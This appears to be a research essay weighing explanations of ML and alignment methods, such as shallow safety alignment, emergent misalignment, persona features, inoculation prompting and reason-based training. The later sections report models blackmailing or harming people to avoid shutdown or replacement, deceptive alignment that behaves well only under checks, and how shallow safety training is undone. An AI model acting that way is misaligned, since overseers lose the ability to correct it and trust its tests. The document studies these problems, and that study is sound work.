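| Guarantee | Adam | Converges on convex problems | 2014 | Counterexamples | Refuted |
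| Guarantee | Adam | Converges if its settings suit the problem | 2022 | Proof stands | Confirmed |
| Guarantee | RLHF | Perfect training reaches a known distribution | By 2022 | Proof stands | Confirmed |
| Guarantee | AdaBoost | Large margins limit the test error | 1998 | Proof stands | Confirmed |
| Reinterpretation | Dropout | Averages many networks | 2012 | Averaging separate networks did worse | Narrowed |
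| Reinterpretation | Dropout | Penalizes large weights | 2013 | The penalty alone fell short of dropout | Narrowed |
| Reinterpretation | Dropout | Approximates Bayesian inference | 2015 | The spread need not shrink with more data | Narrowed |
| Reinterpretation | RLHF | Approximates Bayesian inference, so the penalty is essential | 2022 | True reward also rose without the penalty | Narrowed |
| Reinterpretation | Adam | Is sign descent with shorter steps where gradients are noisy | 2025 | A fixed constant could not replace the noise estimate | Confirmed |

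The totals are:

| Grade | Mechanism claims | Guarantees | Reinterpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Narrowed | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Displaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuted | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Too vague to test | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out muP and central flows, which made numerical predictions, and the polynomial theory behind state-space models, which came before the method. The polynomial theory would have been the only displaced one.

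Guarantees have the best score, but that means little because a correct proof stays correct, and anyone could raise the score by adding more theorems. None of the four fully explains why a method succeeds in practice.

### How much the rate depends on the counting

The mechanism claims are the most useful for judging a new explanation of why a method works. Only 2 of the 16 (13%) were graded "confirmed". If narrowed claims also count as successes, the rate is 56%. It is hard to say which rate is right, because a narrowed claim can still be partly correct. Smoothness, for example, explains only part of batch normalization's benefit.

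Sixteen claims is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share that held up would run from 3% to 36% under strict scoring, and from 33% to 77% if narrowed claims count.

The explanations in the table are not a random sample. Many people know about internal covariate shift partly because an experiment refuted it, and a paper that merely confirms an accepted explanation attracts less attention. Suppose that failed claims are three times as likely to become well known as successful ones. To correct for this, each success has to be counted three times. With narrowed claims counted as successes, the 9 successes and 7 failures become 27 and 7, and the success rate rises to 79%. But the bias could also go the other way, because researchers get little reward for refutations and many bad explanations may be forgotten.

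Some methods also have several entries in the table. Large networks have four mechanism claims and AdaBoost has one. A single row covers 24 complexity measures. Each could have had its own row, but the 24 failures would not be independent evidence. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) notes that the two large tests of such measures used the same type of network and the same two image collections.

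| Way of counting mechanism claims | Only confirmed claims succeed | Narrowed claims succeed too |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 13% | 56% |
| Equal weight for each method | 21% | 65% |
| A separate entry for each of the 24 measures | 5% | 23% |
| Failures three times as likely to become known | 30% | 79% |
| Successes three times as likely to become known | 5% | 30% |

This kind of correction can't account for explanations that nobody has tested, such as several of those for Muon. If there are nine untested mechanism claims for every tested one, there are 160 claims in all, including the 16 tested ones. The share of the 160 that would hold up at least in part could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the untested claims would, to 96%, if all of them would.

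All six refuted mechanism claims are from before 2020, and nobody has refuted any of the four later ones. Researchers may have become better at testing explanations before publishing them, but there has also been less time to refute the later claims.

### Discarded theories in the rest of science

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a controversy in Paris around 1900, in which Leo Tolstoy and others argued that the many theories science had discarded proved that science can at best make predictions, not show what the world is like.

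The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's successful theories are probably false, because many successful past theories were. The best-known modern version is in Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory about things we still think exist, one could find half a dozen successful ones about things we now think don't, such as the heat fluid in Carnot's theory. Scientific realists, who believe that the best current theories are at least approximately true, reply that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle.

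Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, objected to the form of Laudan's argument, regardless of what the historical examples show. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, extended the objection to both sides of the debate and explained it with a medical test. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, but only one will have the disease. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2% chance of having it. Many people, including doctors, guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is.

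A theory's success is like a positive test for its truth. Suppose that all true theories succeed, and so do 5% of false ones. If only one past theory in 121 was true, there were six successful false theories for each successful true one, as in Laudan's estimate. But if half of today's theories are true, there are 20 successful true theories for each successful false one. The test is equally reliable in both periods, and only the share of true theories among the candidates has changed. The realists' argument also depends on this share, which nobody knows. Dyck's *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* finds a later attempt to rescue that argument inadequate.

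The failure rate of past explanations in machine learning may not apply to new ones. It would overestimate how often new explanations fail if researchers now discard more bad ideas before publishing, or underestimate it if the field's growth has produced more careless papers.

Moti Mizrahi tried to improve on Laudan's hand-picked examples with a random sample. According to *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), a blog post, he searched four Oxford reference works for entries with "theory" in the title, found 124 and drew 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15% of these 40 theories, or 27% if theories still under debate count as abandoned. The blogger praises the attempt but notes that three of the four books are dictionaries of current science, which are likely to omit discarded theories. Scientists have also had less time to find evidence against recent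 theories.

A similar search through machine-learning textbooks might count internal covariate shift, a refuted explanation, as an accepted one, because some textbooks still present it as fact.

Magnus and Callender argue that even a perfect random sample of past theories would not settle the matter. They compare it to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. The draws are evidence about the first urn only if both urns contain the same mixture, and the two sides dispute whether past and present theories do. Lewis thought one would need a survey of all past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful. In machine learning, that would include explanations of methods that didn't work, which few people write down.

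Some realists accept that most past theories were false but argue that the parts responsible for their best predictions often survived. Carnot's principle about temperatures is an example, and many of the narrowed explanations in machine learning are similar. But the sound part is hard to identify in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists false assumptions that led to impressive predictions, including some that astronomers used to predict the position of Neptune.

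Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about theories in general with "retail" arguments, which use the evidence for one particular claim. Physicists, for example, came to believe in atoms because of specific experiments, without first working out how often theories about atoms are true. This advice suits machine learning, where researchers can often directly test a claim about a mechanism.

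A good test can matter more than the choice of base rate. If a correct mechanism claim passes a certain experiment 90% of the time and an incorrect one passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is correct by nine. Starting from the strict rate of 13%, the probability that the claim is correct rises to about 56% after one pass and 92% after a second, independent one. Passing one good experiment therefore changes the estimate about as much as switching from the strict rate to the lenient one.

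### Does coming second make an explanation less credible?

Many of the explanations in the table were built to fit known results. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a fault in itself. Predictivists hold that a result supports a theory more if the theory predicted it than if the theory was built to fit it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Popper and Kuhn among the supporters of this view, and Mill and Keynes among its opponents.

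The case against giving extra credit for prediction is that the theory and the evidence are the same whichever came first. Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought the extra support comes from the other reasons people usually have for a theory they propose in advance. In an example from Colin Howson, 300 of 1,000 tickets drawn from an urn are black. These data strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though the hypothesis was built from them.

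Explaining known data can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that researchers cannot have falsified data to suit a hypothesis that nobody had yet thought of. By the same argument, a machine learning benchmark result that predates an explanation cannot have come from tuning the experiment to support that explanation. Dellsén does not deny that prediction has advantages of its own.

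Maher's case for prediction uses coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses that look random, writes down the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 600 billion billion billion, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, while the first person's list provides no evidence of one.

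Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people expect the pattern to continue, and there is little reason to trust one more than the other, even though one predicted the results and the other had already seen them. In Lange's view, trust should depend on whether something connects the results, so that the first 99 are evidence about the next. A correct prediction can reveal such a connection when the pattern itself doesn't.

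Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the value of prediction by overfitting, which is a risk for any theory with many adjustable parts. They use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to estimate how well a model will predict:

score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a model's score is its log-probability minus its number of parameters. A model with 2 parameters and a log-probability of −50 scores −52. A model with 10 parameters and a log-probability of −45 fits better but scores −55, so the simpler model should predict better. Knowing which model came first adds nothing for anyone who can calculate both scores. The order is informative when people cannot see how a theory was made, because a theory that correctly predicted data it was not built on is less likely to be overfitted.

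This makes timing useful only as a sign of something else, and many philosophers now hold this middle view. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that timing matters by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Worrall asks whether the evidence was needed to fill in a detail that the theory's main idea had left open. If so, it supports the detailed version only for someone who already has other reasons to accept the main idea. Most explanations in machine learning are verbal, so nobody can count their adjustable parameters, and timing is one of the few clues to how freely they were fitted to the evidence.

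Researchers also have freedom when they can search through many candidates, because a paper that reported only the one that fit would look convincing even if it fit by chance. If the 40 or so complexity measures that Jiang and colleagues compared had nothing to do with test error, and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing related to it, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would appear related.

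Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a deliberately absurd theory of two puzzling effects: double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as networks grow, and grokking, where a network starts to do well on new data long after memorizing its training data. In an example of each, they showed that the number of primes among the network's rounded weights tracked its performance on new data. They then made up a reason why training might favour primes. The pattern is real, but it is no reason to believe the theory, because someone who tried enough properties of the weights would probably find one that fit.

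Bayes' rule shows how much support such freedom costs:

P(explanation given result) = P(result given explanation) × P(explanation) / P(result)

Take a method that lowers the test error, and suppose that if weight size has nothing to do with its success, the method is equally likely to make the weights smaller or larger. One researcher has reasons to think that it works by making the weights smaller, and gives this a probability of 20%. If the weights do get smaller, the probability rises to

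1 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%

If they get larger, it drops to zero.

A second researcher thinks that weight size is somehow the reason, and also gives this 20%, but will write that small weights help if they get smaller and that large weights help if they get larger. Each version starts at 10%. If the weights get smaller, the small-weight version rises to

1 × 0.1 / (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

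and the large-weight version drops to zero.

| Idea | Before measuring | If the weights get smaller | If the weights get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller weights are the reason | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| Weight size is the reason, whichever way it changes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The second researcher's paper fits the measurement perfectly, but the idea that weight size matters is no more probable than before. The small-weight version rose from 10% to 20% only by taking over the probability of the version that failed. The calculation doesn't use the date of writing, so someone who had the first researcher's reasons but wrote the explanation after the measurement would also be justified in assigning 33%.

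## Which explanations of today's alignment methods came after the methods, and how have they been tested?

Alignment training is meant to make a language model behave as its developers intend. The methods worked before anyone could explain why, and most of the explanations date from 2023 or later. Researchers have since tested several of these explanations, and some have led to better training methods.

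### Does fine-tuning only teach style?

Developers turn a pretrained base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. By 2023 some of these sets contained millions of examples, and developers often added RLHF afterwards.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. The hypothesis came after fine-tuning, but it predicts that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment training.

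For "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. The workers liked its answers at least as much as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65% of comparisons, Google's Bard in 58% and GPT-4 in 43%. It also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

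So 1,000 examples can produce a good assistant. The result is weaker evidence that the examples taught only style, because style also sways the people who judge the answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how far this can go. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on Zhou and colleagues' examples or on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both versions on new problems and asked GPT-4o which answers were better:

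| Training examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that got most of the problems wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. This contradicts the prediction that a few examples are enough for any task.

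Other tests support part of the hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) checked how highly a base model ranked each token in its fine-tuned version's answers. The two models differed mainly on stylistic words, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which still calls the hypothesis a dominant view. A well-designed prompt could also make a base model follow instructions without changing its weights. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain from changes to its last layer alone. This accounted for much of alignment, especially safety and the avoidance of toxic language, but not all of it.

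Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the conflicting verdicts on the lack of a precise definition. They measure how much one has to add to a model θ before it can do a task T with a score of at least δ:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches δ with access to θ

This version of the hypothesis holds that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised a model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on school mathematics, where the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But a model with 3 billion weights stopped improving only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After ordinary post-training, lengthening the program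 beyond about a kilobyte made little difference, although the post-training data had included problems from the same benchmark.

The new definition makes the hypothesis measurable but also weaker. It sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and even a short program can make more than a superficial change. For example, an instruction to give dangerous advice is only a few bytes long.

The hypothesis has been narrowed, because it holds for style, format and much safety behaviour but fails for reasoning. In its favour, it encouraged people to fine-tune with far less data. Zhou and colleagues attributed the success of so few examples to careful selection, but that explanation has held up less well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets and got better results than with careful selection.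 However, their judges were GPT-4 and PaLM-2, and GPT-4o's assessments of mathematics answers are a reason for caution about such judges.

### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that the training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They used this to explain why safety training is so easy to undo.

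Such training can meet its objective by changing only the probability of a harmful answer's first token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 tokens long and its first token has a probability of 0.5. If training cuts that to 0.005, the whole answer becomes 100 times less likely, even though the other 99 tokens are as likely as before. Training could get the same reduction by making every token about 4.5% less likely. A loss that depends only on the probability of the whole answer, as DPO's does, has the same value in both cases. In the first case, though, once a harmful answer has begun, the model is as likely as before to continue it.

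The explanation implies that safety should last longer if developers protect those early tokens, and Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that does so. It also implies that training which reaches further into the answer should be harder to defeat. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports such results for three models trained with DPO on examples in a new order. It measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the new order. The models trained in the new order were also safer in tests designed to get past the opening words.

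The paper credits this improvement to depth. But total suppression over the first 128 tokens also rose about threefold, including on the opening tokens, so the new training may work because it is stronger everywhere. A cleaner test would move the suppression deeper into the answer while keeping the total the same.

The shallowness also seems to affect what models do more than what they can detect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal activity at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could tell it from a harmless one. The paper proposes a defence that uses this signal at any point in an answer.

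Measurements by Qi and colleagues and by others confirm that their finding describes standard safety training in the open models tested. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the finding as consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. The finding is a less complete explanation of fragility, since Qi and colleagues note that safety can be deep or shallow in ways unrelated to a token's position.

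### Characters learned from text

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment.

One explanation is the persona selection model. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes it as the idea that post-training brings out and refines a particular character, which largely determines how the model behaves. On this view, an assistant that slips flaws into people's code is probably malicious in general, so training on such code brings out a malicious character.

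Bayes' rule gives a rough illustration of the persona account. Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is well-meaning and 1% that it is malicious. A malicious assistant writes insecure code half the time and a well-meaning one 1% of the time. One insecure answer raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Gradient descent does not perform this calculation, but the example shows how narrow evidence could change a model's behaviour everywhere. It also implies that an innocent reason for the same code should prevent the change. If the user asks for insecure code for a security class, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Betley and colleagues had already tried this and found no broad misbehaviour, so the persona account fits the result but did not predict it.

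The stronger tests look inside the network. Researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity, called features, that correspond to recognisable themes. To steer a model, they add a multiple of a feature's direction v to its activity h at some layer:

h′ = h + av

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified several "misaligned persona" features, including a "toxic persona" with an especially strong effect. Strengthening these features made models misbehave, and weakening them reduced the misbehaviour. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the proposed cause in both directions.

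Training on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment. This is what one would expect if the earlier training had changed which character the model plays but not its abilities. The toxic feature also sometimes revealed that a training run was going wrong before the ordinary tests did.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested the account on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from such stories, but the team did not retrain a model without them to see whether the features would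 disappear.

If models learn their characters from text, training them on better stories about AI should make them behave better. Two laboratories tried this and got different results. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude, which fits that idea. They then trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

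OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with less encouraging results. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the three worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the documents about bad AIs led to better behavior than those about good ones.

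The two experiments differ in their models, documents and later training. Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Stories may therefore need later training that builds on them.

Experiments have confirmed that persona features control emergent misalignment, at least in the models tested. The wider claim that alignment training selects a character is still too vague to test in one important respect. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the selected character will be, or whether it will account for everything the model does.

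### Asking for bad behaviour to prevent it

Training data can teach a good habit and a bad one together, as when the answers are correct but flatter the user. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the bad habit, here flattery. They leave the instruction out when they use the model, which then flatters people less than if it had been trained on the same answers without the instruction. Two papers whose titles begin with "Inoculation Prompting" described the method in October 2025, and each offered an explanation based on its results.

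One *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) suggests that if a model already flatters when instructed to, the training examples do little to make it flatter people in general. This agrees with how language models learn. For each token in the training text, the push on that token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises the probability of a flattering phrase from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

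Wichers and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, turn a similar idea into a rule for choosing the instruction. Let T(M, C) be how strongly a model M shows a trait in a context C. The best instruction s makes the bad trait as strong as possible before training while leaving the good one weak:

T_bad(M₀, C_s) high, T_good(M₀, C_s) low

where M₀ is the model before training and C_s is a context that includes the instruction. They caution that this is a rough model that will not be accurate in every case. But they also found that instructions which brought out the bad trait more strongly beforehand tended to work better, as the pressure account predicts.

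Kutasov and colleagues mention what looks like the same effect in reverse. Training on examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour more when the examples followed an instruction to be ruthless. The instruction makes good conduct less likely, so the model has more to learn from each example.

The rule is hard to follow for harmful behavior, where it matters most. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out bad medical advice or general misalignment as intended, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The best of ten alternative instructions told the model to play a villainous advisor.

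The persona account suggests instead that the method works because an instruction to misbehave gives the model an innocent reason for the bad answers, as the security class did for insecure code. The answers are then no longer evidence of a bad character. The first *Inoculation Prompting* paper also raised a third possibility, that the model learns the bad behaviour in full but ties it to the instruction. If so, the behaviour should return whenever the instruction does.

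*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on models whose training data led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. After training with one inoculation instruction, which was to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, no model identified as Hitler in ordinary use. When the instruction was present, the models identified as Hitler in 90% of answers, and slight paraphrases also brought the identity back. A different instruction reduced misaligned answers to other questions only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking prompts, including one telling the model to adopt an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) character, raised the rate considerably.

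*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) examined which prompts bring back unwanted behaviour after inoculated training. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, a prompt brought the behaviour back more strongly if it put the model in an internal state closer to the one during that training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation and covers only two behaviours. The natural next experiment would be to steer the internal state towards the training state without changing the prompt.

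The pressure account helps predict which instructions will work, but it therefore explains only a change in the model's default behaviour, not the removal of the behaviour. The name "inoculation" suggests a lasting immunity that these models do not have.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers also disagree about whether to give a model rules or reasons. Anthropic's constitution explains the values behind its guidance at length. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published on 29 October, moves in a similar direction. It organizes OpenAI's guidance around five values and argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. That argument is a reason for the policy, and the experiments that bear on it came from elsewhere. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site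 Ifeng reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new guidance and that the company is exploring training methods to help them absorb it.

The claim behind both documents is that a model which learns why a principle matters will apply it in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues came to this view partly through trial and error. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

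| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

The second and third rows both show the AI behaving well, so good conduct alone cannot explain the difference. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test.

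It is less certain that the reasons caused these results. To get answers that included reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect rules, which may also have changed the answers in other ways. The last row has the same problem, because the final rewriting made the answers fit the constitution better in every respect. Answers of equal quality with irrelevant reasons would make a useful comparison. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain several of their findings.

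Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. In one set the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the other that they were American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the stated reasons must have caused the difference.

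The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li and colleagues wrote a document explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, trained models on texts discussing that document, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. In tests where an AI email agent could do harm to avoid replacement, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result, which may help explain OpenAI's disappointing experiment, where no alignment fine-tuning followed the documents. With much more fine-tuning data, however, training on reasoning matched the combined method in the second model.

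Li and colleagues also compared reasons with rules directly. They started with five rules and added either an explanation of each or a longer list of detailed rules of about the same total length. Both additions improved conduct. The reasons did more to prevent one particular failure, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm:

| Document | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
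| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

So reasons have an advantage, but some of the benefit comes from giving the model fuller guidance of any kind.

A team at Google DeepMind then adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash, generating its training data much as Kutasov and colleagues had. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved the model's behavior in all four of the team's safety tests, each of which differed from the training data in important ways. Training on documents helped in most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the principles they were supposed to have but did not reliably act on them.

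The Google DeepMind team also tested its own explanation of why a model agreed too readily with users' delusions. The team suspected the cause was training answers that opened by validating the user's feelings. It retrained the model without those answers, but the model agreed with delusions about as often as before. The test was weak, because the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%.

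The tests support a narrower version of the claim about reasons. Changing only the reasons can change what a model learns from the same examples, and this finding led to a training method that works. But the best results also needed examples of good conduct, and detailed rules provided part of the benefit.

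## How much should an alignment method's explanation be trusted beyond the conditions where the method was tested?

A wrong explanation of batch normalization did little harm because engineers can measure the method's benefits directly on every network they train. But developers need an alignment method to keep working in models more capable than any they have tested, and in situations they cannot safely try out first. They can't yet measure how well it works in those cases, so their reasons to expect success must come partly from an explanation of why it works. People who use Monte Carlo dropout to judge unfamiliar inputs already rely on an explanation in this way.

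### Different models can pass the same tests

Tests are good evidence about more cases of the same kind. A model that misbehaved in 0.1% of situations would have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests, so a clean record over that many tests makes such a failure rate unlikely. But this assumes the model will meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that two models can behave identically on all their training data but differently once people use them. The classic example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to be aligned.

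Suppose developers think there is a 90% chance that training has made a model honest, and a 10% chance that it is honest only when a check appears likely. Either model would pass every test in which a check appears likely, so passing more of these tests leaves the probabilities at 90% and 10%. To learn more, developers need a test on which the two models would behave differently, or knowledge of what the training changed inside the network.

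### How much depends on the explanation

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines a similar problem in reports on catastrophic risks. A report may put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

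The same formula works for an alignment method in new conditions:

P(method holds) = P(holds if explanation is true) × P(true) + P(holds if explanation is false) × P(false)

"True" can be read loosely here. Ord and colleagues ask only whether a theory is adequate for its purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. By this standard, a narrowed explanation can count as true if it still covers the new conditions.

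Suppose the method has a 95% chance of holding if its explanation is true. The table gives its overall chance of holding, for three assumptions about what happens if the explanation is false:

| Confidence in the explanation | 90% chance of holding if false | 50% chance if false | 10% chance if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.7 | 93.5% | 81.5% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
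| 0.3 | 91.5% | 63.5% | 35.5% |

If a method has a 90% chance of working even when its explanation is false, confidence in the explanation hardly matters. This is the case for batch normalization, and for an alignment method used in conditions close to those in which it was tested. If that chance is only 10%, the explanation is the main reason to expect the method to work, and the method's estimated chance of working falls by more than half as confidence in the explanation drops from 0.9 to 0.3.

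A method can hold up even if its explanation is false, and a true explanation doesn't guarantee that it will. If the method has an even chance of holding when the explanation is false, it is more likely than not to hold even if we are only 30% confident in the explanation. Past mechanism claims succeeded 13% or 56% of the time, depending on how they are counted. Using those rates as our confidence would give the method in the middle column about a 56% or 75% chance of holding.

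Those odds might be good enough for a method whose failures do little harm, but high stakes require much more confidence. Suppose a method cannot fail if its explanation is true but fails half the time if the explanation is false. To keep the overall chance of failure below 0.1%, developers would have to be more than 99.8% sure of the explanation.

It is hard to be that sure of any scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top journals. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong and never be retracted.

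They also split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are right. If these are 90%, 80% and 99% likely, the whole argument has a 71% chance of being sound. Adam's original convergence theorem failed because of an error in its calculations, whereas the RLHF formula is weak because it models training as perfect.

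A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two safeguards rest on unrelated explanations, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are. But explanations of alignment methods may share assumptions. For example, both may assume that a model behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. If it doesn't, both safeguards could fail.

Nobody can measure most of these probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the Challenger disaster of 1986, in which a space shuttle broke apart after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper accepts that such estimates are imprecise and contested, but argues that people have nothing better to use when they must choose whether to act.

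### Whether to act without a theory

In the alchemy dispute, LeCun compared attacking a field for its lack of theory to criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. On this view, engineers should build what works while others try to explain it. Alignment research has largely followed this approach. Hoogland observes that every alignment technique in practical use is an existing deep-learning technique with different data. If researchers had insisted on a theory first, they would have had no RLHF to study. Much of what they know about the flaws of reward models came from seeing what happens when optimization goes too far.

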